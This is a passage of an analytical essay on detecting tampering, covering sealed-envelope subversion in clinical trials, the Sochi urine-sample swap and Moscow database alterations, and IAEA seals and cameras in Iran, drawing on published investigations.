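The organisers next plotted envelope numbers against the order in which patients joined. A clinician who used the envelopes in order would produce a straight line. The published plot, which covers one surgeon, is missing envelopes 3, 11 and 16, and shows that patients 15 to 20 got envelopes 14, 18, 20, 24, 22 and 23. The trial office already had the forms that recorded this, but nobody seems to have acted on them until the patients' ages looked wrong.

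The plot does not show how the clinicians did it. Kennedy and colleagues found five changes of order, but the skipped card differed from the card used in only two of them. Somebody skipping envelopes to get a particular treatment would have skipped the other treatment every time, so the changes look more like carelessness. The ages therefore suggest something that the plot could not show, perhaps that clinicians read the cards early and chose patients to fit. Clinicians might also have guessed the allocations, because the organisers followed each random block with the same block, treatments swapped, and someone who kept a log might have spotted the pattern. Kennedy and colleagues discount this because the length of the blocks varied at random, and they blame the concealment.

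The organisers left the three clinicians' results out of the final analysis, which removed at least the 97 patients those clinicians had enrolled by envelope. This was sensible, and because the organisers based the decision on patients' ages rather than the outcomes of the operations, they had less room to favour either operation. But the exclusion protects the result only if the test caught every clinician who had misused the envelopes. The clinicians outside the five busiest had enrolled just 64 patients by envelope between them, far too few to check each clinician individually.

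Kennedy and colleagues say that people who corrupt envelope schemes are often well-intentioned. A surgeon who wanted to spare a 75-year-old a long anaesthetic may have considered this ordinary good care. In this trial, though, it would have made the new operation look better than it was by giving it the younger patients, the opposite of what the simple theory about helpful doctors predicts.

The table's comparison of envelopes with telephone also doesn't isolate the effect of central custody, because the organisers replaced random blocks with minimisation at the same time. Minimisation assigns each new patient so as to keep the groups similar on chosen characteristics. Age, in three bands, was one of them, so the new method would have evened out the ages to some extent even if clinicians had gone on cheating. The improvement is consistent with central custody having stopped the tampering,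 but the envelope phase is stronger evidence of tampering, because the gaps there need an explanation whatever happened later.

### Finding tampering by its effects

Statisticians usually advise against testing whether the groups in a trial differed at the start. Schulz and Grimes give the standard argument that if the randomisation was sound, any difference arose by chance, so testing whether it did is pointless. They add that such tests may tempt researchers to leave awkward differences out of their reports. But the argument assumes that the randomisation was sound, which is what an inspector wants to find out. Vance Berger, a statistician whom Kennedy and colleagues cite, defends the tests for that reason.

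The main weakness of comparing the groups' average ages is that it misses small-scale cheating. Suppose patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, which is roughly right for the hernia trial, and a clinician enrols 13 patients in each group. Chance alone will produce a gap in average age of 15 years or more about one time in twenty, so a smaller gap doesn't prove cheating. If the clinician swaps a 75-year-old and a 45-year-old between the groups, the gap grows by less than five years. The clinician would have to make about four such swaps before the test was likely to detect the cheating.

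With many more patients, a test can detect much smaller differences. In *Failure of randomisation by "sealed" envelope* (Lancet, 1999), the statistician Richard Peto was suspicious of a cardiovascular trial that had used sealed envelopes, because its groups showed small but highly statistically significant differences in height, weight and blood pressure.

Another approach is to pool many trials. In *Allocation concealment in randomised controlled trials*, Clark (2022) looked at the age gap between groups in every trial included in a review and calculated I², the percentage of the variation between trials that chance does not explain. I² should be close to zero if patients were properly randomised. It rises even when some doctors favour one treatment and some the other, which could cancel out in an average gap. I² exceeded 30 per cent in five of 12 reviews from leading journals. Other patient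 characteristics can be better clues than age. In a review of back-pain trials, I² was 22 per cent for age and 56 per cent for patients' pain scores at the start, which probably matter more to a doctor choosing a treatment.

*Poor allocation concealment methods* (2019) grouped trials by how well they had concealed the allocation. I² for age was 0 per cent where concealment was good, 1 per cent where it was adequate, 33 per cent where it was inadequate, and 94 per cent where the published report left the method unclear. Some of the teams that did not properly explain their custody may have had something to hide, though a team that writes careless reports may also record ages carelessly. Pooling cannot identify which trials were compromised, so its main use is to show reviewers when to investigate further.

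### Taking the sequence away from the recruiter

The obvious remedy is to give the sequence to someone who does not recruit. Schulz wanted whoever prepared it to have no part in judging eligibility, giving treatment or assessing results. Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson (2016), in *Allocation Concealment in Randomised Controlled Trials*, call this separation the keystone of a robust trial. A central telephone or web service achieves it by acting as a trusted intermediary. The clinician names the patient, and the service records the enrolment before it reveals the assigned treatment, so a clinician who dislikes the assignment cannot remove the patient from the record.

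Having an intermediary allocate treatments depends on the intermediary understanding the job. Schulz heard of a couple of cases in which doctors rang a central service, asked for the next few allocations together, and got them. One pharmacy, which charged a trial $150 per patient for randomisation, ran out of one of the two drugs over a weekend and gave everyone the other to avoid slowing enrolment. A trialist surveyed for *Exploring engagement with authors of randomised controlled trials to develop recommendations* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) worried that a central office with an open list could collude with a caller to steer certain patients.

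Even an honest and competent service cannot protect an allocation sequence that people can guess. Kennedy and colleagues mention another trial in which clinicians subverted the allocation despite a central telephone service, probably because the blocks were predictable. Trialists use blocks, which are short runs of allocations containing each treatment equally often, to keep the groups the same size. If a block has two places for treatment A and two for treatment B, and the first two patients get A, the next two must get B.

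Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials*, calculate that when one treatment is ahead by one patient, a recruiter who guesses that the other comes next will be right 83 per cent of the time. This figure averages two situations in a block of four patients. After the first patient, two of the three remaining places are for the other treatment, and after the third, the only remaining place is. Over a whole block, a recruiter who keeps a log and always guesses the treatment that is behind will predict about 71 per cent of allocations correctly without touching a seal, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin. This method works best when the trial balances treatments separately at each hospital, because the recruiter can then see every earlier allocation that matters. In a small 2005 survey, four of 25 recruiters said they kept such logs to try to predict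 the next allocation.

If an independent coin toss allocates each patient, recruiters cannot predict the next allocation. Yet Kahan and colleagues found that only four of 152 unblinded trials published in four leading journals in 2010 had used this method, known as simple randomisation. In *Choosing and evaluating randomisation methods in clinical trials*, Bruce, Iflaifel and colleagues (2024) held discussions with 25 researchers from 20 British trials units. The researchers generally thought unpredictability more important than balanced groups, because statisticians can correct for imbalance afterwards but not for guessing, but few of them used simple randomisation. One programmer recalled losing sleep over a trial in which 20 of the first 24 patients had gone into one group, with no way to check whether something was wrong. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about once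 in 650 trials. Faults are harder to notice under simple randomisation because it lacks the regularity that helps inspectors detect them, which is the same regularity that helps recruiters guess.

### Why envelopes survive

In *Envelope use and reporting in randomised controlled trials*, Clark, Dean and colleagues (2021) found that 29 of 338 trials (8.6 per cent) published in four leading medical journals in 2017 and 2018 used envelopes to conceal the allocation, down from about 17 per cent in the early 2000s. Only seven of the 29 reports described the envelopes well enough for a reader to judge them. In a wider range of clinical journals, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues found that 17 of 95 trials (18 per cent) published in one month of 2019 used envelopes, while 35 per cent used a central service. Some specialities rely on envelopes far more. *Trends in research on pain relief during oocyte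 retrieval for IVF/ICSI*, a review of 51 fertility trials, judged the concealment sound in 28, of which 26 used sealed, opaque envelopes.

*Oral nutritional supplements for older hip fracture patients at nutritional risk (NUTRI-MUSCLES)*, a small trial published in January 2026, used good envelopes but had weaker custody. A staff member with no clinical role in the trial prepared the envelopes and wrapped the slips in foil. The envelopes were kept in a cupboard in a locked room that only research staff could enter, and investigators handed them out. The people with the most reason to look inside therefore had access to them. Some blocks had only two places, so anyone who recognised such a block and knew the first allocation could be certain of the second. Nothing suggests that anyone cheated, but readers cannot verify this.

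Official guidance still allows envelopes. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which advises researchers on writing trial plans, warns that envelopes fail if someone can unseal and reseal them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, its counterpart for published results, gives sealed and stapled envelopes with foil as an example. A trialist surveyed by Clark and colleagues objected to staples because a motivated person could unpick and replace them, as Edwards had done in St Louis.

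Kennedy and colleagues want trialists to stop using envelopes immediately unless they have no alternative, which is sometimes the case. Clark, Dean and colleagues asked researchers why they had chosen envelopes. Of the 12 who replied, five mentioned the budget. Others mentioned unreliable internet and telephone connections or the need to assign a treatment within minutes. One team had tried a text-message service and found an error in it. Clark argues that banning envelopes in such places would lead to weaker studies or none at all, and cites earlier research in which envelopes worked with careful record-keeping and monitoring.

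That seems right for emergency wards and remote clinics, but much less so for a well-connected hospital trying to save money. Even a remote clinic can borrow the most useful part of central custody, which is an independent third party. A clerk or a nurse from another ward could keep the envelopes and write down each patient's name before opening one, provided somebody first explains why the order matters. *Adequacy and reporting of allocation concealment*, a review of 234 trials, accepted envelopes only where an independent third party had handled them, and found just five trials where a third party had opened them.

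## Russian doping samples and laboratory records

In Olympic doping control, the athlete seals a urine sample and an outside laboratory tests it under a code number, which is the arrangement that reviewers of clinical trials ask for. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, though, the laboratory was not neutral. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, also ran Russia's national anti-doping laboratory in Moscow, which the Russian sports ministry financed. He later described how his staff and the Federal Security Service (FSB) replaced Russian athletes' urine at night. In 2019, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules for testing, collected the Moscow laboratory's records and found that someone had altered those too.

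### The A and B bottles

Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated the Sochi allegations for WADA. In *The Independent Person Report*, McLaren (2016) explains that each athlete's urine goes into two bottles, A and B. The laboratory opens the A bottle and screens the urine. If it finds something suspicious, it runs a second analysis on the A urine, and the athlete can then ask it to open and test the B bottle. The B bottle therefore protects athletes against laboratory mistakes. Testers also keep urine for years so they can retest it with better methods.

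The urine sample bottles at Sochi were glass with plastic caps and came from the Swiss company Berlinger. Each bottle had its own number, marked on both the glass and the cap. The cap clicked up to 15 times as it was screwed on, and a toothed metal ring inside stopped anyone from unscrewing it. A laboratory had to break the cap to reach the urine, so an intact cap with the right number was supposed to prove that nobody had opened the bottle.

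In Johnston's terms, the cap was both a lock and a seal. Treating it only as a seal and inspecting it closely for damage would have been safer, but people who believe that a cap can't come off intact have little reason to look inside it for scratches. Berlinger stood by the design. The company replied to the first report that it did not know what methods the inquiry had used, and that it regularly re-examined its kits and had them independently tested. The reply is quoted by Citizens Commission, a website critical of McLaren's inquiry.

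### Through the laboratory wall

Rodchenkov fled Russia in November 2015 and told his story to the New York Times in May 2016. *Affidavit of Dr. Grigory M. Rodchenkov* describes the routine step by step. In the year before the Sochi Games, athletes froze urine when they expected to test clean, often in soft-drink or baby-food bottles. Rodchenkov's staff tested it, and the FSB stored it in freezers in its own building, about 100 metres from the Sochi laboratory.

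During the Games, a doping control officer wrote the bottles' code number on a form, along with the urine's specific gravity (its density relative to water). The code was meant to hide the athlete's identity from the laboratory. But the athlete or a companion photographed the form and texted the picture to Irina Rodionova, an official at a state sports-training centre, who forwarded it to Rodchenkov. He then drew up a table of the bottles to swap that night.

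Foreign scientists and observers worked in the laboratory by day, so the swappers waited until they had gone. Rodchenkov says the samples left the Olympic village at about 1 a.m., while McLaren puts the swapping at around midnight. Rodchenkov and his deputy, Yury Chizhov, first walked round the building to make sure no outsiders remained. Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who ran the reception area, completed the chain-of-custody paperwork and wheeled the B bottles to a locked store. He then slipped the protected athletes' B bottles into his lab coat and carried them to the room where staff measured out urine from the A bottles. This room was inside the secure zone and shared a wall with room 124, which was outside it.

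Chizhov had arranged for a hole in that wall the previous autumn. A plastic cover made it look like a disused power socket, and a piece of furniture hid it by day. Kudryavtsev passed the A and B bottles through the hole to room 124, where FSB officer Evgeny Blokhin was waiting. According to McLaren, Blokhin had clearance to enter the laboratory as a sewer engineer for a contractor and used an office on the fourth floor near Rodchenkov's.

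Blokhin took the B bottles away and brought them back within two hours, opened, with their caps still usable. Nobody from the laboratory saw how the FSB opened them. Rodchenkov and Chizhov poured the urine away, washed the bottles, refilled them with the athlete's clean urine and put the caps back on. Kudryavtsev returned the bottles to their places, and in the morning the day shift tested the A samples. The laboratory had not needed the FSB's help with the A bottles, because it breaks their caps anyway.

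The B bottle was a poor check on the A bottle because both spent the night in the same building. The swappers could change both, and the two would still match in any later comparison. Soal's records had an independent copy only because Broad kept one in Cambridge. The Sochi samples left Russia only after the Games, when the stored bottles went to a laboratory in Lausanne.

The paperwork didn't help either, because the man who recorded the bottles' arrival also carried them out of the store. He could record the delivery accurately and leave out their removal through the wall. The foreign observers could have caught him only by staying all night or putting their own lock on the store.

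### Checking the whistleblower's story

If Rodchenkov's account was true, the stored urine and bottles would show several things that other people could check without trusting him. There were good reasons to doubt him. He had run much of the scheme himself. In December 2014, when WADA asked the Moscow laboratory to keep its samples for collection, the laboratory destroyed about 8,000 of them, and an earlier WADA commission had not believed his explanation. McLaren's team also did not find his fingerprints or DNA on the B bottles.

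The most useful prediction was that some replacement urine could contain unusually high sodium. The replacement had to match the specific gravity recorded on the form, so Chizhov added table salt if it was too dilute and distilled water if it was too dense. He ignored differences of up to 0.002. Raising the specific gravity of a litre of urine from 1.010 to 1.020 takes roughly 14 grams of salt. This adds about 240 millimoles of sodium, which is more than the amount ordinarily found in a litre of urine, though a smaller correction might go unnoticed.

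McLaren had a London laboratory test 40 A samples, and six contained far more salt than a healthy body produces. That proportion can't be used to estimate how common swapping was, because his team had chosen 32 of the 40 for their specific gravity or for marks on the bottles.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) then commissioned a fuller study from Michel Burnier, a kidney specialist at Lausanne University Hospital. Schmid, Mitchell and colleagues (2017) report in *IOC Disciplinary Commission's Report to the IOC Executive Board* that Burnier used 250 samples from the 2010 Vancouver Games to establish the normal range for elite athletes. Of 130 Russian samples from Sochi, 13 had sodium levels more than three standard deviations above the Vancouver average. If sodium levels follow a bell curve, about one untampered sample in 740 would be that high, so 130 samples should include one at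 most.

In its decision on the ice hockey player Anna Shibanova, the IOC (2017) adds that the B samples gave consistent readings, and that nobody would have measured the salt if Rodchenkov had not mentioned it. The IOC also concedes that a normal reading does not clear a sample. Burnier did not look for unusually low levels, so the study could not detect watered-down urine.

The swappers needed salt only because someone outside the laboratory had measured the urine before they received it, and they had to match the measurement on the form. Adding salt distorted the sodium level, which nobody had recorded but anyone with the bottle could measure later. The form recorded very little about the sample, but it made an undetectable swap difficult.

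A DNA match does not rule out a swap, because the 37 athletes on the main list of protected competitors had supplied their own clean urine. A swapped sample from one of them should match the athlete's DNA, and the London tests did find matches. Mismatches were more likely where the planning had been hurried. Officials added the women's ice hockey team to the scheme late, without testing the players' urine beforehand, and *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) describes male DNA in samples from two of the players. A Swiss laboratory later found mixed DNA in two samples, one of them Shibanova's, which makes a mistake in London a less likely explanation.

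McLaren's team also had an expert examine the caps of 11 B bottles from athletes it suspected, and all 11 had marks inside that suggested tampering. This finding supports Rodchenkov's account, but like Randi's report of a disturbed envelope, it is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The expert also worked in a hurry because WADA had given McLaren only 57 days for the first report. According to the IOC's *Forensic analysis of Sochi samples* (2017), McLaren's evidence was meant to show the whole scheme and was not enough to convict individuals, so the IOC set up a second study.

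### Marks inside the caps

The IOC gave this study to Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist at the University of Lausanne. Champod needed to know what both untampered and tampered caps look like. His team, with Berlinger's involvement, worked on bottles from the same production lot as those used at Sochi. They spent two months learning to open and reclose a bottle with tools that fitted Rodchenkov's description.

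The examiners then sorted the marks inside the caps into three kinds: those left by manufacturing, those left by ordinary closing, when the spring, ring or glass touches the plastic, and those left when someone forces a tool inside or pushes the metal ring out of place. Champod called the third kind T marks. The marks are too small to see without magnification, and one bottle could take several hours to examine. A second team reviewed every conclusion without knowing what the first had decided, and Sweden's National Forensic Centre audited the method.

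By the end of November 2017 the team had examined 163 bottles: 127 B bottles from Russian athletes at Sochi, 12 controls, and 24 blind samples to test the examiners. The table gives the results for the 127 Russian bottles and the number in each group with one of Burnier's impossible salt readings.

| T marks inside the cap | Bottles | What the marks indicate | Bottles with impossible salt |
|---|---|---|---|
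| Several | 25 | Over 1,000 times more probable if someone had forced the bottle open | 10 |
| One or more isolated marks | 18 | Neutral | 2 |
| None | 84 | Over 10 times more probable if nobody had opened it | 1 |

The third column gives likelihood ratios, which raise or lower the odds of tampering in the same way as the invented figures for the envelope at Clamart. If an investigator thinks, before looking at the cap, that there is one chance in a hundred that someone opened a bottle, finding several T marks would raise the odds of tampering to about ten to one in favour. If the bottle belongs to an athlete on the protected list, and the investigator already puts the odds at nine to one in favour, finding no T marks would reduce them only to about evens.

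The ratio for unmarked bottles is the weaker of the two because it depends on the skill of the person opening the bottle. Champod told the IOC that his own team left fewer and lighter marks as they practised, and that a well-trained operator might leave none. Rodchenkov said the FSB had mastered the technique a year before the Games.

The salt readings provide a check that does not depend on the Lausanne team's skill. Somebody had almost certainly opened the 13 bottles with impossible salt readings, and only one of them, or 8 per cent, had no T marks. That is close to what Champod's ratio predicts, though with so few bottles the true rate could be as high as a third. The 13 bottles also allow a rough estimate of how many were opened in total. Of the 127 bottles, 25 had several T marks. If about ten in every 13 opened bottles have several, someone had opened about 32 of the 127. This assumes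 that the salted bottles were typical and that no unopened bottle had several T marks. The estimate does not extend to all 232 Russian bottles, because the IOC chose which ones Champod should examine first.

Champod (2017), in *Summary of the methodology development and the results obtained*, also found signs that the swappers had help at the collection stage. Every cap his team received had turned through at least 12 clicks. For 15 of the 25 bottles with several T marks, the team could estimate from the position of the marks how far the cap had turned before someone forced it. Every estimate was 12 clicks or fewer, so these bottles had not been fully closed.

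Schmid and colleagues infer that the people who closed these bottles left them loose on purpose, and the IOC counted this as evidence against the athletes. The first inference seems reasonable, but the second is much weaker. Rodchenkov says the athlete puts the cap on and then hands the bottle to the doping control officer, who tightens it a final time. A corrupt officer could therefore have left the cap loose, and Rodchenkov says some officers were corrupt.

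### The athletes' appeals

The IOC found that 43 Russian athletes had broken the doping rules at Sochi. It disqualified them from their events and banned them from all future Olympics, and 42 of them appealed. On 1 February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) announced its decisions in 39 of the appeals. It cleared 28 athletes and restored their results. In the other 11 cases it confirmed the violation but replaced the lifetime ban with exclusion from the 2018 Winter Games. It postponed the other three appeals, all by biathletes.

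The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) gave its reasons in two sample cases in April 2018. The IOC had to prove its case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", and more serious accusations required more cogent evidence. It had to show that the athlete had personally and knowingly taken part in a sample-swapping scheme, not only that the scheme existed.

The evidence against Aleksandr Zubkov, a bobsledder, met this standard. His samples contained more salt than human urine can naturally contain, and DNA tests confirmed that the urine was his. A DNA match would ordinarily help to show that nobody had replaced the sample, but the salt indicated that somebody had, so the match meant that the replacement urine had also come from Zubkov. The panel had heard no plausible innocent explanation and concluded that he had supplied the urine before the Games so that others could make the swap.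 An enemy could in theory have framed him by adding salt to his real sample, but this would have made little sense in 2014, when nobody was checking salt levels.

The cross-country skier Alexander Legkov won his appeal. Sports Integrity Initiative (2018) attributes the difference between the two rulings to the salt content of the stored samples. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2017/A/5379 Alexander Legkov v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2018), the IOC argued that a successful conspiracy would leave little direct evidence, so the lack of it did not show that Legkov was innocent. The athletes replied that the IOC's reasoning was circular because it assumed they were guilty.

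An athlete's file could lack direct evidence because the athlete was innocent or because, as the IOC rightly noted, a good cover-up destroys evidence. The lack of it therefore can't count in favour of guilt, and other evidence has to distinguish the two cases. Marks inside a bottle cap are strong evidence against whoever held the bottle that night, but only weak evidence that the athlete knew about the tampering, because athletes no longer control the bottle after handing it over. An athlete's name on the protected list has a similar limit, because officials wrote the list.

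The court's panels did not rule on whether a scheme had existed, because their mandate covered only the individual cases. The IOC quoted the court's secretary general as saying that the decision "does not mean that these 28 athletes are declared innocent". Sports Integrity Initiative concluded that anti-doping rules are designed to punish athletes and work poorly against corrupt institutions. That seems right, because the forensic evidence was strongest against the laboratory and the FSB, and neither was on trial in these appeals.

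### The redesigned bottle

Berlinger released a new version of the bottle in September 2017. In January 2018, a few weeks before the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, the doping laboratory in Cologne warned WADA that people might be able to open the new bottles by hand after freezing them. Laboratories routinely freeze B samples for storage, so the fault could appear without an elaborate attack. The organisers went back to an earlier model for the Games.

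This illustrates Johnston's point that a seal cannot be judged separately from its use protocol. Testers who attacked the new bottle only at room temperature could have approved it in good faith. Even a perfect bottle would have solved only part of the problem at Sochi, because the people who wanted to open it had a private room, all night and spare bottles to practise on.

### Two copies of the Moscow database

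McLaren describes how Russian officials in Moscow usually hid doping without having anyone open a sample bottle. When the laboratory's first screen of an A sample suggested doping, staff stopped work on it and told the sports ministry. The deputy minister, Yuri Nagornykh, identified the athlete and replied "save" or "quarantine". If he replied "save", the laboratory reported a negative result to WADA and falsified the screening result in its own database. This method would have been too risky at Sochi, where foreign scientists were in the building, so the conspirators swapped urine instead.

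Russia held the Moscow laboratory's records, which were important evidence. In his affidavit, Rodchenkov listed the database, instrument data and stored samples among the things that would confirm his story, and he urged the IOC's commission to draw the obvious conclusion if Russia refused to produce them.

WADA got round this in October 2017, when a whistleblower supplied a copy of the database. Schmid and colleagues say that it covered January 2012 to August 2015, and that WADA's investigators accepted it as authentic after a rigorous process. The head of the investigation thought it was strong evidence of a protection programme, but that it could not prove on its own that a particular athlete had used drugs. WADA therefore also wanted the files that the laboratory's instruments had produced.

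These files were still in Moscow, in a laboratory that Russia's Investigative Committee had sealed off for a criminal case. In September 2018 WADA lifted its suspension of RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency, on condition that the Russian authorities hand over the data by the end of the year. The authorities missed the deadline but let a WADA team copy the data in January 2019.

WADA's investigators and forensic experts from the University of Lausanne then compared the official database with the whistleblower's copy. WADA announced the results that November. Hundreds of suspicious screening results in the whistleblower's copy were missing from the official database, and someone had deleted or altered the related instrument files. Some of these changes dated from 2016 or 2017, after the scandal broke, and others from December 2018 and January 2019, after Russia had agreed to hand over the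 data. WADA said the changes affected 145 of the 298 athletes whose records it most wanted to examine.

Someone had also planted messages in the official version that appeared to show Rodchenkov and his colleagues falsifying results to extort money from athletes. These messages, which were absent from the earlier copy, matched what Russian investigators were alleging about him. Genuine messages that implicated another senior staff member, whom Russia was putting forward as a witness, were missing from the official version. To hide the changes, someone had set computer clocks back so that the files would seem untouched since 2015, and had deleted the record of the commands.

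A difference between two copies does not show which one is false. Rodchenkov's opponents could say that the whistleblower had altered the earlier copy, and WADA could not trace its custody through neutral parties. Traces of backdating and deletion in the official version were therefore essential, because they showed that somebody had altered the data in Moscow after the date of the earlier copy. But without the earlier copy, investigators would have found it much harder to work out what was missing, and might have mistaken the planted messages for real ones.

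A full copy was also more useful here than a hash, because nobody could have recovered the lost entries from a hash. Like Broad's copies of Soal's score sheets, the copy preserved any falsehoods already in the records, and staff had been falsifying results for years by then. They had evidently not removed every trace, since the database still contained hundreds of suspicious results in 2015.

Schmid and colleagues quote an August 2017 letter in which Russia's sports minister and the head of the Russian Olympic Committee regretted "serious violations" but blamed individuals and denied that the state had ever organised doping. The Russian authorities attributed some of the database differences to the way the software worked, and others to changes made by Rodchenkov and his former colleagues, some of them remotely after leaving the laboratory. Ordinary software behaviour might explain some missing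 entries, but it is a poor explanation for backdated changes or invented messages that supported one side's case. The theory of remote tampering also requires Rodchenkov's side to have planted evidence against him in a laboratory that the Russian authorities had sealed.

In December 2019 WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant and proposed four years of sanctions, which RUSADA disputed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled on 17 December 2020 that RUSADA had broken the rules by failing to ensure that WADA received authentic data. The court halved the proposed period to two years, during which Russian athletes could not compete under their flag at the Olympics or world championships. The panel said the shorter period did not mean it approved of what RUSADA or the Russian authorities had done.

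WADA had less to prove in this case than the IOC did in 2018. The IOC had to connect each swapped sample to something a particular athlete had knowingly done. WADA only had to show that the data was not authentic, because its 2018 condition made RUSADA responsible for delivering authentic data, whoever in Russia held it. WADA did not have to identify who had deleted the records or show that RUSADA had ever touched them.

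## Nuclear seals and cameras on the inspected state's premises

WADA had to collect one set of records from a laboratory that Russia controlled. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, works under such conditions all the time. The inspected country owns the uranium, machines and buildings, and its staff are often alone with the agency's seals and cameras for months. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) calls this a "backwards security problem". Unlike a bank robber, the suspect in treaty monitoring owns the vault and has a whole state's money and engineers, while the inspectors are away much of the time.

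### Between visits

Inspectors count and measure the nuclear material when they visit, and seals and cameras cover the time between visits. *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, describes their purpose as continuity of knowledge, which means ensuring that nothing changes between inspections. Suppose inspectors measure the uranium in a cask and seal the lid. If the seal is intact two years later, they can still rely on that measurement. Otherwise, they have to measure again because the contents may have changed.

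The IAEA calls continuity of knowledge "the ultimate assurance that material is not diverted from peaceful use". That seems too strong, since a seal on one cask does not help inspectors find uranium that a country never declared. The agency has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place around the world. It reports that inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. With some 275 inspectors regularly working in the field, that is about 100 seals each, on top of their other duties.

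The standard seal is a metal cap no larger than a coin. Heidi Smartt described how the agency checks it in an interview with Nuclear Engineering International. Before a seal goes out, staff scratch the inside and add solder to give it a unique pattern, then photograph the result. An inspector attaches the seal with a wire. Months or years later, an inspector cuts the wire and returns the seal to headquarters in Vienna, where staff open it and compare the inside with the photograph. A forger therefore has to match a pattern that is hidden while the seal is in use. The material costs perhaps a dollar, but examining the returned seals takes the work of about two people.

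Staff in Vienna do this check after the inspector has left the site, so by the time they spot a forgery, the host may have had weeks to hide the evidence. Inspectors can check some other seals on the spot. One of these, which the IAEA calls COBRA, is a loop of fibre-optic cable with many cores. Closing the seal cuts some of the cores at random, so light shone through the cable makes a unique pattern. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with a new photograph at the next visit. A newer seal works on the same principle, and its reader takes photographs for comparison with the originals. The IAEA planned to deploy this seal more widely from 2023 and eventually to replace all the metal caps.

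A seal can show that a door stayed shut, but it is no use on a workshop where people come and go all day. Cameras record what happens there, and they either send encrypted data to the IAEA in Vienna or store it until an inspector arrives. The cameras also need protection, so the IAEA seals its own monitoring equipment.

A seal can serve its purpose even when a state openly breaks it. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, an article on how the IAEA judges intentions, recounts that in 2005 Iran notified the agency before removing seals to resume converting uranium. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, held an emergency meeting within days. Iran removed more seals at its Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006, and the Board referred the case to the UN Security Council the next month.

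### How quickly seals fail

Secret tampering is harder to deal with. By 2006 Johnston's team at Los Alamos had studied 244 seal designs in detail, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards. One person with basic tools could defeat any of the 244. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, describes an earlier study that had the same result for all 94 seals it covered. The table gives the totals for the 244 designs.

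| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat a seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each repeat attack | 62 cents | 5 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010), written at their later base, Argonne National Laboratory, gives the same totals, with an immaterial difference in the median cost of a repeat attack, which it puts at 9 cents.

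Price was a poor guide to security. The most expensive seal cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, yet Johnston found that each extra dollar added an average of only about 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. Electronic seals did no better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal had obvious physical damage.

The attack times leave out practice, and the team often needed much longer to become proficient than to think of the attack. The totals do not separate out the IAEA's own seals, and a forgery that passes a quick look in a warehouse may be detected when inspectors compare it with a photograph in Vienna. However, Johnston had not yet seen a seal, even a nuclear one, that required a sophisticated attack, and a state has far more resources than a small team with $78 of supplies.

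The totals don't justify giving up on seals, because about 60 per cent of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, and another 30 per cent had more complicated ones. Some countermeasures involved small changes to the seal, but more often they changed how people fitted and checked it. Most inspectors did not have an untouched seal to compare with the one they were checking. They also needed hands-on training in the most likely attacks on that particular seal, which few organisations wanted to pay for. Johnston concluded that a modest seal used carefully can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly. The IAEA's practice of photographing each seal before it leaves Vienna fits this advice.

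### Iran keeps the recordings

Even careful inspection requires the host to let the inspector in. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept more monitoring than its basic safeguards treaty required. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped meeting its commitments. Iran announced that the extra monitoring would end on 23 February 2021.

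Two days before that date, the IAEA and Iran agreed on a stopgap. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), a report to its Board, says the agency's equipment would continue collecting data for up to three months. Iran would keep the recordings and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, hand them over once the nuclear deal was back in force. The IAEA hoped to restore its continuity of knowledge by reviewing the recordings later.

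The storage media were under IAEA seal, which should have shown whether anyone had opened them. But the seal could not prevent Iran from withholding or erasing the recordings, and Iran kept the agency aware of this. After a one-month extension in May, Iran wrote that it considered the arrangement over but would not erase the data for up to a month. When that month ended, Iran stopped replying formally, although officials let the agency know that the cameras were still running.

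The cameras also needed maintenance. Under the IAEA's standard practice, equipment that does not regularly send data to Vienna must be serviced at least every three months, and that period ended around 24 August 2021. Iran could therefore put the record at risk just by keeping the technicians out.

On 12 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could service the monitoring equipment and replace its storage media. The media would stay in Iran under two seals, one from the IAEA and one from the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. Inspectors did this work between 20 and 22 September at every site except Karaj. The IAEA reported that Iran turned them away from Karaj on 26 September. *Iran Fails to Fully Honour Agreement on Monitoring Equipment, IAEA Says* (Murphy, 2021) reports that Iran's ambassador said Karaj had never been part of the agreement.

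#### The missing recording at Karaj

Four IAEA cameras monitored a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An attack damaged the site on 23 June 2021. Iran blamed Israel and removed the cameras itself.

The state showed the four cameras to inspectors on 4 September, more than ten weeks later. One was in pieces, one was severely damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed the media without examining their contents. The remains of the fourth camera, the one in pieces, did not include its storage medium or recording unit.

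Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site* reports that an unnamed Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the storage device. When asked whether the device could have vanished in the attack, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said, "We have doubts about that", according to AFP's *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (2021).

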